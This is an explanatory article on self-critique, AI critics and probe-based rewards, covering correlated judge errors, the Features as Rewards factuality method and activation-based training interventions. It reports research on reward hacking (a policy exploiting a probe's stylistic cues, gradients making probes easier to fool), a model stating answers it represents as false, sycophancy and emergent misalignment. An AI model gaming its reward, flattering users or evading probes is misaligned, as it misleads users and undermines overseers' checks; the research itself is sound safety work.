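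A model may fail to use information it has, and checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It is hard to find two factors of 8,051 by hand, but easy to confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap, and defines it as how much the average quality of a model's answers rises when the answers are weighted by the model's own verdicts. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64%, are correct, so training on them could help. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 40%.

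Revision also has to avoid breaking correct answers. If a model starts with accuracy p, fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of its correct ones, its new accuracy is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

This is an improvement only if p is below f/(f + b). In the CodeContests experiment, self-critique fixed about 2.5% of the wrong programs and broke 23% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 10%. Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

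Outside evidence made self-critique much more useful in the same experiment. When the model used test results to critique its programs, its accuracy rose to 11.76% and it broke no correct programs. Test results without a critique raised accuracy only to 8.97%, so writing the critique helped the model use them. The CTRL critic also reached 11.76%, without seeing any test results for the program, but its training reward came from tests. A critic can therefore benefit from outside evidence during training as well as in its prompt.

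There is also evidence that models can judge better than they write even without outside information. In the mathematics study, the teacher continued the student's incorrect solutions to problems it could usually solve by itself. Its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from near the end of the student's solution, and it often repeated the student's wrong answer. But when the teacher was asked to list errors in the same partial solutions, without the correct answer, between 73% and 81% of the errors it reported were valid. This share stayed about the same even where the teacher almost never reached the correct answer by continuing. The test measured only precision, so the teacher may still have missed many errors.

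Models often fail to use this ability on their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors either in their own answers or in text from someone else. Many corrected an error only when it came from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The blind spot is roughly the share of corrections lost when the error appears to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but didn't do so without the cue. *Cross-Context Review* recommends having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own.

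None of this helps when the model lacks the knowledge it needs, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out. Checking a fact often depends on the same memory as recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test on factual questions that found no advantage for checking over recall, but argues that checking does have an advantage for some facts. The argument against self-critique is therefore strong when knowledge is missing, but too pessimistic about errors that a model could recognise if it checked.

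### How many faults do current critics find?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total. Some of those that didn't match a planted error may identify real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check, so the test measures recall, not precision.

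The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test on 200 mathematics preprints with real errors that their authors corrected in later versions. This test also counts only the known faults a model finds, with no penalty for false reports. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper and other models between 2 and 7, so its longer lists gave it an advantage that such a penalty might have reduced. These newer tests therefore leave CriticGPT's trade-off between finding and inventing faults largely unmeasured.

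Models find fewer faults when they aren't asked to look for them. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. The models detected the flaw 52% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 60% of the time. When a model detected a flaw, it could usually locate it.

Flattery can also suppress criticism. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators, and models trained on their preferences, often favour flattering answers over truthful corrections. A critic trained on such preferences could learn to flatter too. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models gave in to a user's view more often when it was presented as conversational feedback than when it was part of an evaluation task. Developers may therefore get franker critiques by presenting an answer as a text to assess instead of as the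 user's opinion. The scoring guide for flattery in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) includes praise that replaces necessary criticism. Measuring a critic's precision won't detect this problem, because a critique that only praises reports no false faults.

The policy can also be too agreeable and give up a correct answer when a critic objects. *ReCrit* (2026) trains against this by basing the reward on whether the answer was correct both before and after the criticism.

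### Why a second critic may miss the same faults

Developers can add more critics, but these often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority verdict was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be reasonable disagreements.

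This is consistent with the gain from pooling in Litvak's test, which counted a fault as found if any system reported it. A majority vote, by contrast, can reject a fault that only one judge identifies. Pooling catches more real faults, but it also includes every critic's false reports.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

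Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much these similarities matter. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of false claims if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

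In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. The tests used two types of probe to read the models' verdicts from their activations. With one type, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With the other, the rates were 8.9% and 8.4%.

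Probes caught more false claims than the models' written verdicts. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written verdicts, but 9.1% when the researchers used probes. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

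## How can a model's internal activations be turned into a reward?

Gorbett and colleagues found that probes can catch errors that a model's written verdicts miss, so a probe might replace the judge in reinforcement learning. With a feature reward, the policy writes an answer and a probe uses activations to score it. The probe adds little computation because it is tiny compared with the language model and needs only activations that the model already computes as it processes the text.

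### Evidence that models represent more than they say

Activations contain information about whether an answer is right. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over each of its solutions to mathematics problems. At every layer, a linear classifier could use these averages to tell correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time. Some of this information is present before the model starts to answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small probe to predict success from the activations on the question alone. The probe worked moderately well, and it did about as well with less than 1% of the numbers in a layer as with all of them.

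A probe like that may only detect that a problem looks hard. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer better evidence that a model can represent one answer and give another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which it had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. Training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with evidence that a program could check. In ten runs, the model learned to answer "derivable" on at least 80% of the puzzles where that answer was false. A linear probe fitted before this training still separated derivable from underivable statements, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

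Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, suggests three possible reasons why a model would state something it represents as doubtful. The model may not treat the task as factual recall, since it also learns to write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded it for confidently making things up because nobody checked the facts. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write the answer.

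Detecting doubt doesn't give developers a direct way to remove it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the activations of seven models, with up to 7 billion parameters, along the direction that a probe used to detect false statements, but this didn't produce factual answers in any of them. A reward is less direct, because the policy has to find text that scores better.

### The reward model as a probe

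The linear layer at the end of an ordinary reward model works much like a probe. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the reward model's score as

r = w · h + b

where h comes from the final layer. Only the squeezing function σ of a linear probe is missing. Training the network beneath that layer, as developers normally do, may not always be necessary. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which a linear probe on a language model's activations predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

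A reward model can be hard to understand even though its last step is simple. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into a contribution from each component of the network, then replaced each component's activations with those from another answer and measured how much the score changed. The contributions predicted these changes poorly (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03).

Other probes can read other properties from the same network. In an early example, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which reward models can learn from labellers' preferences. The researchers trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to give sycophantic answers a positive score S and others a negative one. They then replaced the reward R with

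R − λS

and chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did among answers to the same prompt. If rewards typically vary by 2 points and sycophancy scores by 3, λ is 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. Suppose a gushing review of a user's poem has a reward of 4 and a sycophancy score of 3, and a balanced review has 3 and −2. The gushing review wins under the original reward, but the penalty reverses the order, with 2.5 for the gushing review and 4 for the balanced one.

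Papadatos and Freedman tested the new reward by having a chat model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and selecting the comment that scored highest. In some prompts the user said they liked the poem, and in others that they disliked it. As the number of candidates grew, the selected comments depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the new one. But Papadatos and Freedman didn't train a policy on the new reward, and training might have found ways to score well that never appear among 32 ordinary samples.

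### How a feature reward can teach a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards*, the paper that Goodfire summarises, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking claims usually requires a web search for each one, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times during training. The group therefore ran the searches once and trained probes to predict the results.

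Gemma first wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, listed the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were undecided.

For each unsupported claim, Gemma then chose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and wrote a response. Before training, it kept about 40% of the unsupported claims. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. Gemini graded about 660,000 of these corrections and retractions, again with web search.

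The group trained four probes on these labels, using the original Gemma's activations. During reinforcement learning, they work as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer, and a localisation probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate prompt, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct a flagged claim. It writes 32 responses.
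4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each response. One probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error, and another the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing.

These probes are more complex than w · h + b. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to give some tokens more weight than others.

The last two probabilities provide most of the reward. Gemma also acts as a judge of style, so an unreadable response earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. An acceptable correction earns its probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. An acceptable retraction earns

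0.65 × (probability of success − λ)

with the same limits on the part in brackets. The penalty λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the acceptable responses. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, and without these adjustments the policy might do little else.

In one test answer, the trained policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked that merger in 2019. The first two probes located and flagged the claim. The policy then wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction.

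Suppose the same claim had come up in training, in a group of four responses. Three give wrong years, and the probe gives each a 0.15 probability of success. The fourth is a retraction, with a probability of 0.9. With λ at 0.1, its reward is 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52. The group's mean reward is about 0.24, so the retraction has an advantage of +0.28 and each wrong correction −0.09. If one of the wrong corrections had instead given the right year, with a probability of 0.9, its advantage would be +0.47, compared with +0.09 for the retraction and −0.28 for each remaining wrong year. The policy therefore learns to correct a claim when it can and to retract it otherwise.

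### Why calibration matters

This comparison uses scores from two different probes, so it depends on their calibration. A probe is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are false. If the correction probe scored corrections too favorably, the policy would learn to guess at corrections when it should retract.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the probe still ranked the puzzles well after training, but its scores had shifted so far that, at the original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles.

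Prasad and colleagues report that their probes were well calibrated on validation data. The results on new answers are consistent with this. The classification probe flagged claims with scores between 0.7 and 1, so if it was calibrated, between 70% and 100% of them should have been false, and 85% were. This is a weak check because the range is so wide. The developers also had to choose how much a retraction is worth, which they set with the factor of 0.65, and calibration can't determine the right value.

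Because the frozen copy processes only the text of a response, the reward, like a preference label, can't show whether the policy itself represents a correction as true. The copy's activations provide an estimate of whether the text is right, and this estimate takes little compute. Using a frozen copy also makes the probes harder to evade, since the policy can change its score only by changing its words.

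### What makes up the 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced false claims by 58% on about 1,000 new questions. Gemini did the grading and had also supplied the labels used to train the probes. The table breaks down the reduction, using averages of the group's three test runs.

| System | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
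| Trained policy, unaided drafts | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, minus the false claims it fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

Without the probes, the trained policy would keep only the first 10 points of the reduction. The other 48 require the probes to run while the policy writes. For each flagged claim, the policy produces 32 responses, and a probe picks the best one among those that take the most common action. Sampling 32 responses adds little to the total, since the group's figures imply a reduction of about 57% with a single response.

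The largest part of the reduction comes from inserting responses into the running text. The policy continues writing after each correction or retraction, so later claims are less likely to build on the error, and the policy may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect doesn't require training. With the same probes and inserted responses, the untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% overall, with 24.9 points coming from insertion. Training with the feature reward therefore added about 26 points when each system wrote one response per flagged claim.

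The policy achieved this while making almost as many claims as the original model. Its unaided drafts averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 for the original. With inserted responses, the average fell to 59.1, but the share of claims that were false fell much more, from about 28% to 16%.

Many errors still got through in the full system. The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and of those, the policy fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Retractions also don't supply the correct fact, so a reader of the Siemens answer learns that the year is doubtful but not what it should be.

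Training also made the policy worse at defending true claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it 29% to 44% of the time, while the trained policy almost never did. For example, one answer about contract law included what appears to be an invented example, in which a sculptor named Moreau refuses to finish a statue. After the probe flagged it, the policy objected that no such sculptor was known. Such errors are predictable because the reward gives credit for good corrections and retractions but none for keeping a claim. The policy wrongly altered nearly one true claim per answer. The 58% figure subtracts these mistakes, but the policy has still learned to defer to the probe instead of checking whether it is right.

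In about 3% of answers, the inserted responses disrupted the text. For example, when asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail, then wrote that it didn't know the case at all. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

### Comparison with self-judgement and imitation

The probes were better at choosing corrections than Gemma's own written ratings. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged false claim, then chose one using either Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 or the probes' scores. A single random response fixed or properly retracted the claim 17% of the time. Choosing by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes' scores raised it to 34%.

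The group concludes that Gemma's activations rank the responses well even though the model can't produce this ranking when prompted. That may be right, but the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on more than 600,000 responses graded by Gemini, while Gemma had no training as a judge. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma to judge responses using the same labels. In an earlier version of the project, the group trained a policy on Gemma's own ratings, and the policy made more false claims than before. The group did not repeat this training with the final method.

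Imitating good responses was less effective than the feature reward. When the group fine-tuned Gemma on the data they had collected for the probes, false claims fell by 39% with inserted responses, compared with 57% from reinforcement learning. The unaided drafts didn't improve. The fine-tuning result comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

### Costs and side effects

The main practical advantage of the probes is their price. Scoring responses for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 processors and cost $3,818. Gemini with web search would have had to check 32,768 responses per step. At $35 per thousand searches, the same 300 steps would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much, not counting charges for the text Gemini writes. Goodfire puts the whole training run at about $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with $3,818 for the rewards alone, but both figures are far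 below the cost of using Gemini.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the probes' labels. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would take about a million searches, and grading 660,000 responses would take another 660,000. At the same price, these would cost roughly $58,000, so the saving for a single run is closer to fivefold than ninetyfold. The labels are a one-time cost, however, so the saving grows if developers train for longer or reuse the probes.

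The policy's other abilities changed little. Its score was within about a point of the original model's on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matters because the method is meant to make a model more factual. Some of the other scores are weak evidence that abilities were preserved. For example, the group measured the original Gemma at 23.3% on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8%, so their setup may have hidden changes in mathematical ability. When Gemini compared unaided answers from the two models, it chose the trained policy's 50.9% of the time.

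### Passing a gradient through the probe

A probe can also act on the policy more directly than through a reward. With a feature reward, the probe's output is just a number r attached to an answer y. The update follows the direction

r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

which contains no information about why the probe gave that score. Alternatively, developers can put the probe's output into the loss and calculate how every weight in the policy affects it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, use

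loss = ordinary training loss + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe reads from the policy's own activations h. Here the gradient passes through the probe and shows exactly which change in h would lower its output.

The toy probe from the first section has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and a constant of −0.5. It assigns the activations (2, −1, 0.5) an 82% probability of deception. If this probability is used only as a reward, the policy receives just that number. Training through the probe also uses its gradient, which shows that moving the activations opposite to w lowers the probability fastest. Subtracting half of w gives (1.25, −1.25, 1), and the probability falls to 44%. This change doesn't require the text to become more honest, so using the gradient makes it easier for training to fool the probe.

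*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also passes a gradient through its probes. It penalises each token by

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score before squeezing, and positive scores indicate the unwanted property. The toy example has a score of 1.5 and so a penalty of 2.5. The penalty disappears once the score reaches −1, and a KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

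Wehner and Fritz also tried a third option, in which the probe only supplies preference labels. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. DPO then used the reply that the probe rated least toxic as the preferred answer and the one it rated most toxic as the rejected answer. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe's labels, and to 11% with labels from a text classifier. The same classifier also measured the final toxicity, which gave its labels an advantage.

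The gradient experiment instead tested whether a penalty could stop a model from becoming toxic when it trains on toxic comments. The penalty reduced toxic replies from 38 to 35 out of 100. Each experiment was run only once, and they used different training data, so the results don't show which method works better.

Using a probe's output as a reward can fail even when no gradient passes through the probe. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe on its activations identified correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when they used the probe's output as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points because the policy exploited stylistic features that correlated with correct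 answers in the probe's training data.

Multiplying the probe's output by the result of an exact check prevented this collapse, because wrong answers received little or no reward. Prasad and colleagues had no exact check but used a frozen copy of the model, far more labels and a judge of style. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these safeguards mattered.

### Rewards based on the model's confidence

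Developers can also reward a policy according to its confidence in its output, without reading its activations. The simplest measure is the probability that the policy assigns to its own words. For long answers, this mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing, since a sentence may have a low probability only because there were many ways to word it. Rewarding this probability would also favour confident errors, and the policy could raise it by becoming more certain of whatever it already says.

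A better approach has the policy state its confidence and compares that figure with the facts. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a method by Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate stated probabilities are, to the reward for correctness. In its simplest form, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the policy earns the most on average by stating exactly 70%.

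This trains the policy to report its uncertainty honestly, but it requires checking whether every answer in training is correct. A feature reward needs such checks only to train the probe. The probe can then score unchecked responses to new questions, as long as it remains accurate on what the policy learns to write.

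## How else can activations guide what a model learns?

A feature reward gives the policy a new goal. Developers can also use activations to control what the policy learns from existing data. They find which concepts a preference dataset rewards, then keep the policy from learning the unwanted ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues developed a method for each step and argued that several existing techniques share one principle.

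### Splitting a reward into concepts

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward r is a sum of terms log cᵢ, where cᵢ is the score that a classifier for concept i gives the answer, this becomes

π₀(y | x) · c₁^(1/β) · c₂^(1/β) · …

so each concept multiplies the starting probability by its own factor. To remove an unwanted concept u, developers subtract its score from the reward:

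r′ = r − λ log c_u

For example, suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. A plain answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for flattery, while a gushing one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If β is 1 and both answers start equally likely, the products are 0.16 and 0.48, so the trained policy favours the gushing answer by three to one. With λ at 1, the flattery factor disappears and the plain answer leads by 0.8 to 0.6. With λ at 2, it leads by 4 to 0.75, because training now penalises flattery. A negative λ would strengthen the concept.

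If labellers find flattering answers more helpful, however, subtracting one concept also removes some of the other.

### Finding the concepts that a dataset rewards

To find these concepts, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each dₖ is a direction in the activations, b is a fixed list of numbers, and zₖ measures how strongly feature k is present, which is zero for nearly all features. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, because it learns its directions by reconstructing activations. A person or a language model then works out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the group's autoencoder had about 65,000 features, with about 128 active at a typical token.

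The group applied it to 259,842 pairs of answers from Dolci, the open preference dataset:

1. They grouped features that tend to occur together, which gave 814 clusters.
2. They sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to the features in either answer, ignoring which answer the label preferred. Using the labels here would have made the later comparison circular.
3. For each topic and cluster, they counted the features that appeared in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, subtracted the reverse count, and averaged the result.
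4. They compared this average with the average for the rest of the dataset. This removes differences that run through all the data, such as a tendency for preferred answers to be longer.

If the average for refusal features is −0.30 among dangerous requests and +0.05 elsewhere, the difference of −0.35 suggests that the dataset trains the model to refuse dangerous requests less often. The group kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

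They then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation across feature clusters. A second version, which starts from the content of the prompt, explained only 58%, probably because many of its prompt clusters cover about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts.

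The method correctly predicted that training on Dolci would make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), because in some pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The model also refused fewer harmless requests after training, so the data made it more compliant in general.

Ai2, which publishes Dolci and the Olmo models, also reported in September 2026 that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Nobody would have written a test for this in advance, so this kind of search could help developers decide what their rubrics should cover.

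### Four ways to keep a concept out

Once developers have found an unwanted concept, they can try to "explain it away". If something other than the policy's weights accounts for the flattery in the training answers, training should push the weights less toward flattery. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of explaining a concept away.

| Intervention | What developers do | Main weakness in the tests |
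|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples or tokens that express the concept | Removing single tokens works less well for diffuse traits |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the concept in the training prompt, then drop the request after training | No consistent benefit for safeguards |
| Activation steering | Add the concept's direction to the activations during training, then stop adding it | Results depend heavily on which answers developers steer |
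| Reward shaping | Subtract the concept's score from the reward | A large λ can reduce other abilities |

Reward shaping is the same operation as Papadatos and Freedman's subtraction of a sycophancy penalty from their reward model's score. Inoculation prompting is less intuitive. If the training prompt asks for flattery, a flattering answer is already likely, so the model learns less from it. Two groups introduced this method at about the same time, one of them in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

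With DPO, prompting and steering can both enter the loss as

−log σ( βΔ + λΔA )

where Δ is the usual DPO comparison between the chosen and rejected answers. ΔA measures how much more the prompt or the steering raises the log probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λΔA). At the start of training Δ is zero, so with no correction this factor is 0.5. If flattery largely explains the preference and λΔA is 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and the pair changes the policy only about a quarter as much.

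To test the interventions, the group taught Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits. They rewrote 5% of the answers for supervised fine-tuning to show a trait, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the preferred answer showed it. The five traits were forced cheerfulness, refusal to take sides, bureaucratic formality, overconfidence, and a habit of mentioning goblins in explanations. The goblin data led the model to mention goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts.

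The interventions generally reduced the traits substantially, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as an overconfident tone, which can run through a whole answer. For the goblin trait, deleting the passages that mention goblins removes most of what the model would learn it from. The test favoured the interventions because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the altered preference pairs and the examples that the group used to find each trait's direction.

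Unaltered data was harder to work with. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best for reducing excessive formatting, such as bold text, tables and emojis, but targeting one kind usually reduced the others too. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more precise but removed less formatting. The group suggests that the autoencoder splits a concept like bold text into several features, perhaps one for web pages and another for scientific documents, so targeting a few of them misses the rest.

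In the safeguard experiments, the group tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at best keep the model from learning that complying with harmful requests is good, while a larger λ trains it to refuse more often than the data alone would.

Concepts that depended on context were the hardest to remove. Dolci made the model more flattering about users' speculative physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising benchmark questions, and more likely to invent links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Shaping the reward against general sycophancy only returned it to its level after supervised fine-tuning,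 even with a large λ. The preference data contained little general sycophancy to remove, and most of the trait was already present before preference training.

### Adding a trait during training to suppress it

The best-known form of activation steering during training uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the activations for a character trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute one for "evil" by having a model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt. They keep the questions on which a judge confirms that both prompts worked, and take the difference between the average activations:

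e = mean(h under the evil prompt) − mean(h under the helpful prompt)

Preventative steering then adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning, with strength α, and removes it afterwards:

h̃ = h + αe

Suppose fitting the training data requires a trait level of 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3. If steering supplies 3 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the trait returns to 0 when developers remove the vector. If steering supplies 5, training pushes the weights' contribution to −2, so without the vector the final model shows less of the trait than it did at the start.

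Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. It was very effective at preventing this in supervised fine-tuning, and the answers stayed coherent. In reinforcement learning, however, it could stop the model from learning its task at all. A likely reason is that the training answers are fixed in supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so steering it with an evil vector changes the answers it learns from.

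Other results are less encouraging even for supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination (invented facts). A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average ratings ranged from 89 to 100. The table shows the average ratings at the highest steering strength, and how steering changed the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

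| Model and trait | Average trait rating with steering (0–100) | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |

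Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The change was mostly an improvement, perhaps because steering prevented some of the damage that the hallucination data did to the models' safeguards. In the sycophancy runs, however, the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%.

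Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a check of general abilities would not have revealed these side effects. Each result comes from a single run. The group steered only one layer, and steering more layers might suppress the traits better.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It removes a concept from the activations during training, so that the model can't use it to fit the data. For one direction v of length 1, the operation is

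h′ = h − (v · h)v

If h is (2, −1, 0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the concept's strength v · h is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4v from h gives (1.76, −1.32, 0.5), where the concept's strength is zero. If a concept covers several perpendicular directions, CAFT removes each one in the same way.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this kind of removal on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing.

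But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, and as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters*, anything that stops a model from learning will prevent emergent misalignment. The random control shows that these particular directions matter, but not that developers can prevent emergent misalignment while still teaching the model the narrow behaviour.

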